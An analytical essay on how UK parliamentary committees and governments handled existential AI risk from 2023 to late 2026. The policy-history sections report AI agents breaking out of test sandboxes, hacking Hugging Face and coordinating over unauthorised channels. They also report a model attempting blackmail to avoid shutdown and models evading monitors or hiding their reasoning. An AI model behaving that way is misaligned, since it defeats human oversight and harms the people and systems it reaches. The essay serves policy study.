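The MPs also had more material available, including the Government's February response on regulation, the international scientific report of May 2024, and the eight commitments on "severe risks" that 16 AI developers accepted at the Seoul summit that month. But their verdict does not seem to have come from this newer evidence. They took their rating of existential risk from the White Paper of March 2023, which was older than the discussion paper the peers had used.

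The election better explains the missing reasons. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes the final report as "rushed out", and the text shows signs of this. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the report on 28 May but wrote that applications for a training scheme had "closed on 31 May", so the drafter presumably expected it to come out later. The MPs also still described the election as "expected this year", although Rishi Sunak had called it the day before they met.

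The MPs agreed with the Government in one sentence and gave no argument, perhaps because they were short of time. Haste does not explain why they agreed, since with another month they might have reached the same conclusion and given reasons for it.

### Witnesses

This table counts everyone who gave oral evidence, by the post in which they appeared:

| Group | Lords | Commons |
|---|---|---|
| University computer scientists and AI researchers | 5 | 6 |
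| Companies and investors | 16 | 6 |
| Ministers, advisers, officials and regulators | 9 | 9 |
| Others, such as lawyers, teachers and trade bodies | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 41 | 33 |

Some people could go in more than one row. Phil Blunsom, for example, was an Oxford professor but is counted under companies because he appeared for Cohere.

The large difference is in the number of companies each committee heard from. The peers heard from at least five that built generative models: Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta and Stability AI. The MPs heard from two leading AI developers, Google and Microsoft, and Microsoft also appeared before the peers. If companies exaggerate the danger, the peers had more opportunity to notice. But the companies they heard from had different interests. Meta and Stability AI released open models, while DeepMind worried about such models.

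The two witness lists are more alike on safety, as each included one specialist in the dangers of superhuman AI, Cohen for the MPs and Stuart Russell for the peers. The peers also heard John McDermid, a professor who studies software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft software. Four people, none of them a specialist in existential risk, appeared before both committees: Dame Wendy Hall, Katherine Holden of techUK, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright specialist.

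Written evidence may have mattered more. Andreessen Horowitz sent its warning about a cartel to the peers but does not appear in the MPs' list of submissions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Cambridge researchers on existential risk sent papers to the MPs but are not on the peers' list. Each committee therefore received an argument that the other may not have seen, and leaned slightly towards it in its conclusion.

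Even so, witnesses are the weakest of the five explanations. The oral evidence can help explain the peers' wording, since they quoted Blunsom and Russell. But the MPs cited no witnesses when they gave their verdict on existential risk, so nobody can show that the oral evidence shaped their wording.

### What the MPs took from the Lords report

The MPs knew the Lords report, and in their own they quoted the peers' description of language models as "very complex and poorly understood" (paragraph 169) and their view that Britain would benefit most from a mixture of open and closed technology (paragraph 174).

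Both quotations appear close to passages the MPs did not use. The description of language models is in paragraph 159 of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report, four paragraphs after its conclusion on existential risk. The remark about open and closed technology is in paragraph 40, and the discussion of regulatory capture begins at paragraph 43. The people who drafted the MPs' report probably saw at least one of the unused passages.

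The MPs may have thought that a report on language models had little bearing on existential risk from AI in general. They may have disagreed with the peers and preferred not to say so, or run out of time. Nothing in the text makes one of these explanations more likely than the others. The text does show that the MPs had a forecast with a date from another parliamentary committee and chose the Government's forecast, which had no date.

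### Form and substance

The committees may have held nearly the same view of existential risk and only worded it differently. "Remote chance" and "low probability" could easily describe the same probability. Both committees also disliked the more fanciful accounts of AI, such as those that treat it as magic or predict a robot apocalypse.

This view is probably right about the likelihood of extinction. Neither committee gave a number, and nothing they wrote shows that the peers thought extinction less likely than the MPs did. The peers did, however, judge that other people's fears were too great, while the MPs agreed with the Government's rating without accusing anyone of exaggerating.

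The committees did disagree about what the Government should be able to do if a company refused to let the AI Safety Institute test a powerful new model. The MPs wanted ministers to name the company, while the peers wanted ministers to be able to stop the release. To address their own worry about regulatory capture, the peers added that the tests must not create "undue market barriers", particularly for developers of open models. The argument for a power to stop releases does not depend on the risk of extinction, because a model that could help someone kill several thousand people would be reason enough to want it.

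## Government policy and the evidence on risk since 2024

In paragraph 211 of its final report, the committee wrote that if people came to see existential risk as more acute, countries should discuss it in international forums. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, did something close to this on 30 November 2026, when he told MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and promised to take the matter to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He was talking about people losing control of AI, and he gave no estimate of the chance of this causing extinction.

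That statement came two and a half years after the report. For most of that time, the Government promised a law on the most powerful AI models, but it had not passed one by the end of the period.

### The reply of January 2025

On 10 January 2025, the Labour government elected in July 2024 responded to the final report. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the response as HC 591. It covered 62 recommendations, according to *Governance of AI*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon.

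Whittaker's account of the government's reply on the twelve challenges covers bias, privacy, deepfakes, copyright, liability and jobs, but not existential risk. Two other summaries from January 2025, Wiggin's *Governance of AI* and SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), don't mention it either. Lawyers write such summaries for clients who want to know about new duties, and the committee had proposed none on existential risk, so the omission may reflect those clients' interests more than ministers' views.

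The committee had wanted national security bodies to lead on existential risk, supported by the AI Safety Institute. Ministers pointed to a Central AI Risk Function, a team that would work with the Institute and help departments make AI risks less likely and less harmful. As SCL notes, the team belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is not a security body.

The committee asked ministers to list the models the Institute had tested and to name any company that had refused access. Ministers declined, saying that the Institute was working with several developers but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published.

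### The promised law

In the same reply, ministers said they would soon consult on "highly targeted" legislation with binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Whittaker expected the consultation in spring 2025. The Government also promised to put the Institute on a statutory footing through an Act of Parliament. According to Wiggin, this was meant to strengthen its part in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, so the change alone would not have let it demand a model from an unwilling company.

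A year later there was still no bill. In a debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained that the Government had "stalled" and left companies unsure what to prepare for (Hansard, 2026). In May, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Commons that the Government was relying on the Institute, a growing industry of private AI testers and "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Hugh Milward of Microsoft had conceded in 2023 that regulating use would not be enough for the most extreme risks.

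By September Narayan was less definite. In a letter to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the Government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two months later Byrne's committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

### The AI Security Institute

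Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who had succeeded Greg Clark as the committee's chair, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the Institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing elsewhere. Kyle also told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from", whereas the testing agreement made at Bletchley Park had left out Chinese companies.

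This was close to the division of work that the MPs had recommended in 2024. Every danger in Kyle's list comes from a person who intends harm. But in a statement to both Houses, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", citing the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025. He said nobody knew the full extent of these risks and that the country must not ignore them.

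The Institute continued its work on loss of control after its name changed. In a written answer of 5 March 2026, Narayan accepted that many experts took the possibility seriously. Three weeks later, the Government said in another written answer that the Institute was studying abilities that might help AI evade human control, and how prone models were to acting against their makers' intentions.

Ministers continued to disclose little about the Institute's access to AI models. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the Institute test their newest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. According to the parliamentary record, Narayan replied that the Government "does not give a running commentary" on such tests.

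Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* cites a September *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the Institute before release, after letting it test Mythos in April. This second-hand account gives no reason for the refusal, but if it is right, a company can cooperate in spring and stop by autumn without breaking any law. US restrictions may also limit which models the Institute can test. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reported that in July Onwurah's committee cited restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies". The MPs were worried about the economy and national security in general, rather than the Institute's testing in particular.

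### Superintelligence in Parliament

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the January 2026 debate by quoting Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who had warned of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. McCallum's warning carries some weight because MI5 is part of the security apparatus to which the MPs had given responsibility for existential risk. But he did not describe the risks as acute.

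Fairfax, who had prepared his speech with the help of the campaign group ControlAI, wanted the Government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatened humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to seek an international ban. He said the chief executive of Anthropic had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, agreed with almost everything he said, but thought his estimate that five years remained to act was optimistic.

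Most of this repeated other people's warnings. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, another Conservative, came closer to new evidence when he described an experiment in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The experiment was relevant to Stephen Metcalfe's question in 2023 about why people could not pull the plug, though this happened in a test and the attempt failed. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green, was sceptical, and said a growing number of experts thought that systems like today's language models would never reach human-level intelligence without something like a physical body. Researchers can test that claim, but she didn't develop it.

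The Government did not share Fairfax's urgency. When Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about superintelligence on 26 January, the Government answered that experts were still debating what it meant and whether it was achievable (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In September more than 70 MPs and peers, a small minority of Parliament, asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The Government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

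The older objection, that present harms matter more, persisted. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published the day before Stan's article, concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The Joint Committee called the law patchy and confused, and noted that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. It thought the Government had taken important steps on some risks, especially those to national security.

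### The incidents of summer 2026

The OpenAI agents that escaped a test in July 2026 communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September, Onwurah wrote to Narayan on behalf of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what companies had to report after such an incident. She also questioned Matt Clifford's appointment to a senior post at Anthropic while he was still chairing a public research agency, which she called a clear conflict of interest. Clifford had defended the voluntary testing agreement before MPs in 2023.

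Three days later, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had also reported incidents. Operators had given AI agents a task and left them alone for hours or days. One agent broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown security flaw. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel their operators had not intended. Some tried to persuade real people to help them, for example by uploading malicious code.

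Narayan also gave reasons for calm. Every incident had happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and some models treated their environment as a simulation even after they had reached the real internet. He thought standard security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented all the incidents.

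That is good evidence that people could have controlled these particular agents, but it is less reassuring about the people in charge. The organisations that failed to take the precautions included the Institute, which the Commons committee had chosen to help monitor existential risk. The Institute stopped the work, investigated and published its findings.

The incidents also settle a point from paragraph 16 of the interim report, where the committee told readers not to think of AI as something that makes "independent decisions". In Narayan's account, people chose each task, but the agent alone decided how to carry it out.

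The Government responded mainly with money and new teams. It committed £115 million of defence funding to two programmes, one on biological dangers and one to build a unit that could respond to serious incidents caused by AI agents. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) added that the country could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own products, although the Government still relied on them to hand over the models.

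### A second Commons inquiry

Byrne's committee opened its own inquiry into AI safety on 13 October 2026. It first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Members then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from the Institute and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The 2023 hearings had included neither OpenAI nor DeepMind.

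The first report followed on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), members identified ten gaps in the law. Several match problems that the 2024 report had left unsolved:

- Nobody has defined what level of risk is acceptable.
- The Institute has no legal right to see a model before release.
- There are too few controls on powerful models that a company trains and uses only internally.
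- Nobody has the power to stop a dangerous release.

The third gap matters most for loss of control, since a capable system might do harm inside a laboratory that never intended to sell it. On the fourth, a Commons committee came close to what the peers had wanted in February 2024. Members listed loss of control, misuse and cyber-attacks among the dangers that might outpace people's ability to manage them. They gave no probability either, but they said someone should set a threshold.

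### The Prime Minister's judgement

On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, and he published the letter the next day. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes its main passages. The Institute's leaders wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain", but believed that AI's capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They knew of "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

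The Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs, questioned Burnham that afternoon. He told them AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, which is the clearest indication yet of who in government is responsible.

The condition in paragraph 211 was probably met for one of the main routes to existential risk, though it seems nobody in government had yet said how often that route would lead to extinction. The Government's own experts had told the Prime Minister that the danger was growing, and he agreed in public. But they described it as a loss of control "with potentially significant consequences for harm", which could mean anything from a large fraud to extinction. The MPs had set no starting figure in 2024, so nobody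 can measure the change.

### The evidence on both sides

Within days, the Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), which reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, one of the few things a human supervisor can read. Models had also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Researchers gave the instructions in these tests, so the results show what models can do rather than what they are inclined to do. Still, the MPs' 2024 advice to check the outputs of unexplainable models looks weaker if a model can mislead whoever is checking.

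The most reassuring evidence comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

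Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, similarly thought "the risk from present models is low" but feared that AI would soon build something far more intelligent, Gaydio reported. Such assessments become less reassuring as models become more capable. Narayan told Parliament in September that the length of cyber-security tasks that models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend.

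Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan gave a different reason for doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They think AI's effects will depend largely on how quickly people and organisations change, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

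The summer's incidents partly support them, because ordinary security measures would probably have prevented every one. Their argument also works well against a gradual loss of control, since slow organisations will be slow to hand over decisions. It is less persuasive about a system that escapes from the laboratory that built it, because such a system can act before any hospital or bank adopts it, as the agents that hacked Hugging Face did.

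### After Seoul

The AI safety summits continued after 2024, but without "safety" in their titles. France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where Britain declined to sign the final declaration, partly because it thought the text did not deal adequately with national security. India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. Britain also worked with smaller groups of countries. The AI Security Institute lists an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June on the safety of advanced AI.

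In September 2026, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a treaty on superintelligence, which he described as "a safety first approach" and not a ban, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

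A week later, Burnham proposed that the G20 agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four principles it would be based on. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should be kept away from people who would misuse it.

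The G20 has a clear advantage over a group of like-minded democracies because it includes both the United States and China. But an agreement would also need what Michael Cohen had called a shared understanding of the risks, and nothing in the announcement indicates that either government agrees with Burnham about the tipping point. The announcement also gives no method for detecting breaches of the compact. As of December 2026, no international forum has decided what to do about the increased risk.

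### Forecasts from 2023

Nearly four years after the first hearing, some of the witnesses' predictions have come due.

| Forecast | Witness | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The extinction scenario is "several years at least" away | Michael Cohen, January 2023 | Right so far |
| A small chance of it within five years | Michael Cohen, January 2023 | Open until January 2028 |
| AI takes over routine work faster than jobs built on leadership or persuasion, over about five years | Michael Osborne, January 2023 | Open until about January 2028 |
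| Models expected within two years could "kill many humans" | Matt Clifford, in the press, 2023 | Period over; no such disaster, but he was describing an ability |
| Companies could "walk away" from the testing agreement | Matt Clifford, November 2023 | Borne out in part, if the report about Anthropic is right |

The company witnesses made fewer predictions with dates, but events have tested their assumptions. Milward could not think of anyone at a company like Microsoft who would be developing systems that plan far ahead. By 2026 developers were leaving agents to work alone for days. Jen Gennai of Google had relied on people to set AI's objectives and monitor the results. In the summer's incidents people did set the objectives, but the agents still did things that nobody had intended. Monitoring worked better only in that people eventually noticed what the agents had done.

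The same incidents count against one of Cohen's expectations. He had doubted that a moderately capable agent would misbehave on a small scale while people could still stop it. These agents did, which gave governments the kind of warning he thought they might never get. But the agents may have been too weak to plan as he imagined. If so, his prediction applies to later systems, and the warnings could stop just as the danger becomes serious.
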